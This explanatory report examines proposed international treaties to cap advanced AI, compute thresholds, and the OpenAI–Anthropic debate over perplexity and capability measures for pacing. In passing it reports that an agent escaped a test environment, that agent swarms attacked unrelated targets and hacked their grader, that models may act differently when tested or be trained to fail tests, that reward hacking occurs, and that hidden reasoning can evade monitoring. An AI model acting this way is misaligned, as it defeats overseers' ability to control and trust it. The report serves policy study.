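# International agreements to limit advanced AI: capability thresholds and the states that stay outside

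## What an agreement to limit AI would contain

Under a proposed international agreement to limit advanced AI, states would forbid the building of AI systems above a set threshold of capability. Most drafts express this threshold as an amount of computing power used to build a system. No binding international cap of this kind exists as of December 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI, sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cap AI capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals to control computing power across borders as still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended with a promise to keep talking, Mills reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

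A few draft agreements exist, mostly written by researchers and campaigners. One of the fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. Later work on the subject often starts from this draft, including *The Closing Window* by Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* by Finke (2026).

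### Training, chips and operations

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model's output fits a very large body of data. Post-training then refines the model, for instance so that it follows instructions. Inference is running the finished model, as happens when someone asks a chatbot a question.

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Hardware speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). AI chips specialise in this kind of arithmetic, and the usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that they would need around a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP, which implies about two years for a run of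 10²⁴. A cap on the size of unsupervised chip clusters therefore backs up a cap on the size of training runs, because a cheat with a small cluster would need a very long time to complete a large run.

The drafts concentrate on training mainly because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it has been trained. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a handful. During training, inspectors have a few very large buildings to watch. Afterwards, they would have to watch every small cluster capable of running the model. Deleting it would do little to help, because its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and no state could prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

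Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists, and by then the limit has failed. They limit the size of the training run instead, because computing power is "an available proxy" for capability. In recent years, models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, accordingly treats training compute as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth examining. It adds that compute is practical to control because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can find, count and withhold them, which they cannot do with algorithms.

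Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Scaling laws describe patterns in past data, and nothing guarantees that those patterns will continue. Better methods also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. Every serious draft agreement addresses this algorithmic progress, usually by letting officials revise the threshold.

### The danger in view

The drafts mainly target superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The central fear is that people would lose control of it. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will pursue in a new situation. Scher and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system with goals its makers did not intend could permanently disempower humanity. They think extinction would plausibly follow, either because the system removed people as an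 obstacle or as a side effect of its other actions. They want the halt to come before AI can automate AI research, since progress might then become too fast for any government to keep up with. They also list dangers that don't depend on losing control of AI, including engineered pathogens, war, mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power, and a government could support a limit on those grounds alone.

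Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst case is. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, which is near the high end of the range of estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

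Scher and colleagues argue that even if the high estimates are wrong, a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, given that regulators of nuclear power act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is fair about the stakes but weaker about the probabilities, because a nuclear regulator works from the failure rates of known components, whereas the AI figures are personal judgements about machines that nobody has built. Someone who distrusts those judgements may still want the ability to stop AI development, but will probably be willing to give up less for it.

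The danger also explains why the drafts are international. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but left other countries unrestricted, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scholefield and colleagues argue that competition between states tempts each of them to neglect safety, whatever its own regulators would prefer.

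### The draft, part by part

The agreement by Scher and colleagues centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and may later admit other members. A Coalition Technical Body handles daily inspection and rule-setting, and either country can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of this body may change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

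The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the scale of strong models in mid-2025, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs in this range may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have both agreed in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Post-training has a separate, lower limit, because otherwise a developer could keep improving a large model trained before the agreement.

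To make this enforceable, members would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, track new chips from the factory onwards, and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. That permission rests on a judgement that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence merely by running, and it would need to be reassessed before anyone signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring gets harder, and could become impossible, the longer capabilities grow before an agreement starts.

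The draft's restrictions on research are the part most likely to shock scientists. They are included because AI capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if a treaty froze only computing power, better methods would still increase capability. The draft controls or prohibits work on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, training spread across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. It does not restrict work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as unavoidable.

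States that stay outside would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. If any state, member or not, is found to be working towards superintelligence, the response begins with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the facilities concerned. Scher and colleagues state these threats explicitly, which many treaties do not, because they reason that deterrence works better when everyone can read the terms and that written terms make abuse easier to identify.

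The agreement has no end date. A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice but must give up its large chip clusters as it leaves. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits for everyone: years of demonstrated success in making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (the alignment problem), expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. These conditions appear in their explanation of the agreement, not in its articles. Under the articles, the limit would rise when the United States and China both wanted it to.

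Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive sites to foreign inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that the political will does not exist yet. They sketch a path in which the two powers start with joint declarations, secure communication channels and notice of large training runs, then test inspection methods on each other before making binding commitments.

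### Where the draft came from

Much of this predates 2025. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) proposed a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, open to every state. Its two tiers were a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above a lower "Danger Threshold". States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. The moratorium could lift if a new international agency obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

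Miotti's older text is stricter in that it would have prohibited possessing and using models above the threshold, as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues dropped that ban because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the threshold, and many had weights that anyone could download. But Miotti left the agency, its inspections and its powers to later negotiation.

In a March 2025 comparison of proposals, Scholefield and colleagues found wide support for compute thresholds but little agreement on the number. That disagreement has lasted. Of eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four name a figure above which training would be illegal, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Scholefield and colleagues also proposed their own treaty, under which crossing the threshold would be legal but would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security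 and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could then have development paused. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three researchers work, calls this the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

The next two steps came from campaigners. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Prince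 Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Scher and colleagues put the number of people who signed in late 2025 in the tens of thousands. The statement does not specify a threshold, inspectors or a penalty. Scher and colleagues presented their November draft as a description of what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

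The November version takes most of its technical provisions, including the training limits, from the earlier text on the book's website, but it changes how decisions are made. The earlier text has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It also lets a developer go ahead with training if the agency has not answered its request within thirty days. In the November version, two powers hold vetoes and no request is approved by default. This presumably makes the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but somewhat less appealing to other governments.

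### Ban, conditional limit, slower pace

Most proposals, including the Statement, provide for an end to the limits they set. Many of the Statement's supporters call it a ban, as Bloomberg did in its headline, but strictly speaking a ban has no provision for ending. Few people propose a ban in that sense, though Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argued in 2023 that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI.

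Finke's model and the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues both set conditional limits. In Finke's model, the cap on training compute rises in steps, each taken when the members find that an agreed condition has been met, until the cap is so high that the agreement has in effect expired. The treaty instead allows development above the threshold to continue unless the institutes judge the risk unacceptable. This difference matters most when the evidence is poor, as it is now. Scholefield and colleagues report that tests of AI models cannot certify a system as safe, and they quote one researcher, Luca Righetti, to the effect that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous either. If the results are unclear, Finke's cap stays where it is. Under the treaty, the outcome depends largely on whether the institutes read their mandate as a duty to be convinced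 of safety or a duty to show danger, and the proposal contains language for both.

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without necessarily stopping it. The word was in use at the United Nations in September 2026, when Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination and added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. An agreement can slow development without forbidding any level of capability, and a treaty with a strict cap may still only slow it. Finke points out that a limit on training compute does not halt progress even when it is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep raising what a training run of the permitted size can achieve. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the restriction on research turns the cap into a halt. A government that removes that restriction because it finds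 it unacceptable has chosen pacing.

Barnett concludes that slowing AI development or steering it towards safer methods would need largely the same infrastructure as stopping it completely. In each case, a state has to be able to see the training within its borders and satisfy its rivals about it. Governments could therefore start on the monitoring before deciding which of the three aims to pursue. Barnett makes an exception for governments that accept far less certainty. A government that relies on liability law or on companies' own safety reports, for example, would have less use for comprehensive monitoring of training runs.

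## Choosing what to limit

An agreement that stops AI development, slows it or makes it wait for better safety methods has to specify something officials can measure. Most treaty drafts use training compute. In the autumn of 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, argued publicly over other measures and released figures that both companies had long kept secret. They were mostly discussing voluntary limits or limits imposed by American law. A treaty would face the same technical problems, and its members would also have reason to doubt each other's figures.

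The candidates differ in who can take the measurement and how early.

| Quantity | Who can measure it | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, or inspectors who can count chips and running time | Before training as a plan, then as a running total |
| Data-centre power | Grid operators, or inspectors on site | Before construction ends |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model | Mostly after training |
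| Prediction loss | The developer, or outsiders with the model and a test text | As a forecast beforehand, then throughout pretraining |
| Speed of self-improvement | The developer, or evaluators working inside the company | After some months of research |

### Computing power and electricity

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their actual speed and the time they run. Developers have to plan all three, so a regulator can refuse permission before anything dangerous exists. A developer could cheat by using undeclared chips, or by splitting one run into parts and declaring each separately. It could also reduce the compute a run needs, without breaking any rule, by using other compute outside the run to find better methods or to produce training data with an existing model.

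Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that better methods already account for so much of the growth in capability that one can learn much less about a model from the size of its training run than from its prediction loss. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan says a company might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

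If so, it may make more sense to limit the total computing power a company uses to improve its models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what should count towards that total. The obvious way to cheat is to relabel the work, for instance by calling a general improvement a safety project. The simplest definition would prevent this by counting everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer some exemptions, so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety research and continue giving outsiders access to their models. They would count doubtful cases, since wrongly restricting a harmless project matters less than letting a powerful one through. They exclude work that needs little computation, which is sensible for a cap on computing power, but such work could include testing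 a very good idea.

A cruder option is to cap the electricity supply of new data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written ahead of President Xi's September 2026 visit to the United States, proposes a negotiated limit on the gigawatts of data centres the two countries can add. It argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, depends heavily on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse agreement would cause a significant delay.

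Power is perhaps the easiest of the five quantities to check, because large connections are hard to hide and take a long time to build. But under a power cap, owners could still install chips that do more work per watt, or move existing chips from serving customers to research. Existing capacity is also very large compared with the limits in the treaty drafts. By a rough calculation, one gigawatt can run about 700,000 H100s, including cooling and other equipment. At less than half their rated speed, these chips would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that Scher and colleagues would permit, in about an hour. A cap on new power could therefore slow the whole field, but it could not prevent any particular model from being built.

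### Tests of dangerous abilities

AI companies already test their models for particular dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes one possible test for biological weapons, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

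A capability threshold ties a limit directly to a harm. A government worried about engineered pathogens could forbid models that help novices make them and leave other models unrestricted, however much computation went into them. But it can find out whether a model gives such help only once the model exists.

Developers under such a limit would also want low scores, and they could get them fairly easily. They could try only half-heartedly to draw out what the model can do, or train it to fail the known tests. Almost no customer pays for skill with pathogens, so hiding it would lose them very little revenue. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase in coming models. He also expects new capabilities that nobody is testing for today, and a list of forbidden abilities would omit those.

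### A limit on prediction loss

Pachocki's alternative is a more general measure, the model's pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Suppose that at four successive points in a sentence a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, the same as if it had given every correct word a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it had given each correct word a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would have been 2, and perfect prediction gives 1. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so perplexities of 4, 2 and 1 correspond to losses of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

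A system's skill at predicting words may indicate how capable it is, even at mathematics or breaking into computers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent. Someone who can predict most of a text needs to store only the parts they can't predict, and predicting the next line of a proof or a program well seems to require some understanding of how proofs and programs work.

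With the essay, OpenAI published scores for its own models, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that new skills appeared as the scores fell, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems. The first model to produce such mathematical results scored about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

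The proposal is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would work the same way. This is a conditional limit of the kind Finke models, except that it is set on loss instead of training compute.

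机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons for using loss: it sums up broad ability in one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do, and can give warning of abilities that no test has yet picked up. Loss can also be measured before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that may carry risks of its own. Developers track loss during pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. Tests of dangerous abilities are much less useful at that point, because a model straight out of pretraining does not yet follow instructions reliably.

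On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under their two principles, which Constantin (2026) sets out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer that wants to pass one must first show that it has enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" and say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that threshold should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They want it shared because, they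 argue, cautious companies fall behind without common rules. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

### One number, several scales

Companies would need a common scale before anyone could set a common limit, and they currently have none. Models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/8. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 8. If another company splits the same word into three tokens, and its model gives each a probability of 1/2, the word still has a probability of 1/8, but the perplexity per token is 2. The second model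 looks far better even though both predict the word equally well.

Anthropic reported a loss of 0.313 for its first Claude model, from March 2023. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026, measured on the company's own code. Lower loss is better, so if these figures were on the same scale, the 2023 chatbot would be far ahead of a system more than three years newer.

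Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion from tokens. The companies would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data, since a model predicts text it was trained on very well. OpenAI's private code is a good choice for OpenAI in this respect, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of unseen text.

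Mowshowitz thinks that comparisons between companies can wait, because how loss changes within one family of models is already informative. That seems right for a company setting its own limits. A treaty, however, would need a separate limit for each developer, and negotiators would have to agree that 0.22 on one scale was as dangerous as 0.70 on another. They could hardly do that without comparing the finished models in some other way.

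### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Much of a modern model's skill in science and programming comes from there. Kaplan sets loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests. The index uses a statistical method that estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is at the same time, so that models which took different tests can share a scale. Anthropic's version relies mostly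 on internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group that created the index. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
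| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on the index. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. There was a similar but smaller mismatch at Anthropic in 2026, where an unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index (175.8 against 177.4).

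Over longer periods, the two measures do move together. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for the Sonnet models to 0.225 for its strongest internal model in November 2026, while the index rose from 130 to 186.3. The Sonnet and o-series models also date from an unusual period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that most of the progress came from later stages of training. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Even so, the same fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability. 机器之心 reports that the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index.

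Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a loss limit would slow progress, using data from open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially under a cap. Companies could then improve their models only in the later stages of development and would presumably put much more effort into them, so the real effect could be smaller. Halving the speed would be a large success for a government that wants to pace progress, but it would not be enough for one that wants a halt.

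Kaplan's second drawback is that the measure would be easy to game. A company near a limit wants its pretraining loss to look worse than the model deserves, and this wouldn't hurt sales because customers don't buy models for their loss. The company could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the end of training, train for a somewhat different objective, or leave the test text in a format that the model has rarely met. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product. Lowering a score on the general capability index is harder, because the company has to sell a worse model or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. This argument holds only for general capability. Narrow tests of weapons skills have the same weakness as loss, because customers don't buy models for those skills either.

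The last objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies would pretrain smaller models and then apply very intense reinforcement learning. They might also include text prediction in that later stage, where it would not count toward the cap. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and if the reward in one of them is badly designed, the model learns to seek a high score instead of doing the task properly. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to such faulty environments.

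Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went into post-training together. The audits scored misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and it is fairly thin. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which might explain some of its good behaviour. The audits also compare larger and smaller pretrained models, but the concern is about adding more reinforcement learning to the same model.

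OpenAI worries about the opposite, that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can monitor it. Kaplan concedes there is evidence for this. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without a written chain of thought as their loss falls, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too, and that capping pretraining but not reinforcement learning is the greater risk. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, so a treaty that capped only one stage of training would rest on an unproven assumption about this.

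Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track general capability after training, results from tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research, including how much of that work still involves people. Together, these measures leave fewer gaps than any single number. But using several gives up the main attraction of Pachocki's proposal, because companies or states still have to decide which measures, at what levels, would require anyone to stop.

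### Limiting the speed of self-improvement

Anthropic's interest in pacing goes back to September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about how alignment fails, but that researchers can learn enough from current models to make an extra year or two worth having.

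The essay proposes three steps, each of which needs more people to agree than the last. A company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei puts this first because other promises to slow down are hard to verify without it, and he compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

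Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection also applies to the choice of measure, because a company that helps to define the unit has an interest in one that suits its own models.

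*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turns from voluntary steps to legislation, for which it lists five principles. The first three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole. The earlier measures produce the information that the later ones need, and they require companies to give up much less. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic meanwhile said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

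A limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would address what many people fear more directly than any other limit, but that speed is very hard to measure. An evaluator has to estimate both how fast research is going and how fast it would have gone without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The best attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it showed.

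Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three simpler indicators: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that perform it, and how the company divides its computing power. A company could appear to improve the first two by having employees approve work that they barely read. The division of computing power is harder to fake, but measuring it brings back the problem of deciding which work counts as improving capabilities.

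Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period, which does not require estimating a speed. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for capability research, and would run safety tests in the meantime. Evaluators inside the company could check compliance from its records. The rule would delay each round of self-improvement by a known amount, but it would not limit how much capabilities could improve in each round.

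### Matching the measure to the aim

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, defines pacing the frontier as delaying when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. By that standard, a measure that describes individual models badly can still be useful if limiting it delays that date. Data-centre power could qualify, and so could loss, if Ivanov's estimate is even roughly right.

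Other aims call for other measures. Tests of dangerous abilities suit a government that wants to prevent one particular misuse and let the rest of AI continue. If the main fear is runaway self-improvement, limits on research computing power and a cooling-off period make more sense than a limit on finished products, because a model can speed up research inside a company long before its release. Loss and the capability index together would suit companies that want to tie each step to progress in safety and already have evaluators inside. They could use the loss to decide when to examine a model closely, and the index to measure what reinforcement learning had added.

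The treaty drafts limit compute largely because rival states would be reluctant to reveal how capable their models are, even though Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself. An inspector needs access to the model to confirm a loss or a test score, and a competitor could use either figure to judge how far its rival has got. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's scores for that reason. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily but still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. The United States and China would presumably be more guarded with each other than an American company is with an American evaluator. Timing is a weaker reason to prefer compute. A state can use a compute limit to refuse a training run in advance, but loss can also be forecast to some extent.

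Counting chips and the hours they run reveals much less about how a model works than measuring its loss or testing its capabilities. It also helps inspectors find undeclared training runs, since even a secret run needs chips, buildings and electricity. Compute is therefore the most practical basis for a limit between states that distrust each other. Where members allow closer access, loss and capability tests can show when the compute limit has become too high.

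## Setting the threshold and keeping it effective

The caps on training compute proposed in the published drafts differ by a factor of a thousand. Any cap will also go out of date as methods improve, so members would have to agree on how to change it over time and whether to restrict the research that makes it obsolete.

### The proposed figures

Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, a table in *How to Catch a GPU* lists three proposals from 2025 that set a numerical limit: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table also includes a treaty that Miotti drafted alone in 2023. Some of the limits apply to the total computation in a training run (FLOP) and others to the speed of a cluster of chips (FLOP/s).

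| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training monitored or regulated from | Cluster speed forbidden above | Cluster speed monitored or regulated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² FLOP | none | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
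| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The lowest caps are below the compute used to train models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI places Meta's Llama-3 70B just under 10²⁵. The largest known training run, for Elon Musk's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. All four models would have exceeded a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but stayed within one of 10²⁷.

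It is much less clear whether the leading models of late 2026 exceed 10²⁷. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run twice the size of Grok 4's would follow within about five months, so the largest runs may already have passed 10²⁷. But if Kaplan is right that a company could stay at the frontier with runs below 10²⁶, a cap of 10²⁷ might not constrain anyone.

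Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training starts to produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They picked a level at which they would not expect 2025 methods to be dangerous, with some room for methods to improve. They also point out that states have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

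A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is based on the scale the industry had already reached. It would have allowed every training run known at the time and blocked the next few increases in scale. Miotti's proposed cap rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2025, even though better methods were a reason to lower it. The increase was presumably a political concession, since dozens of models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by then.

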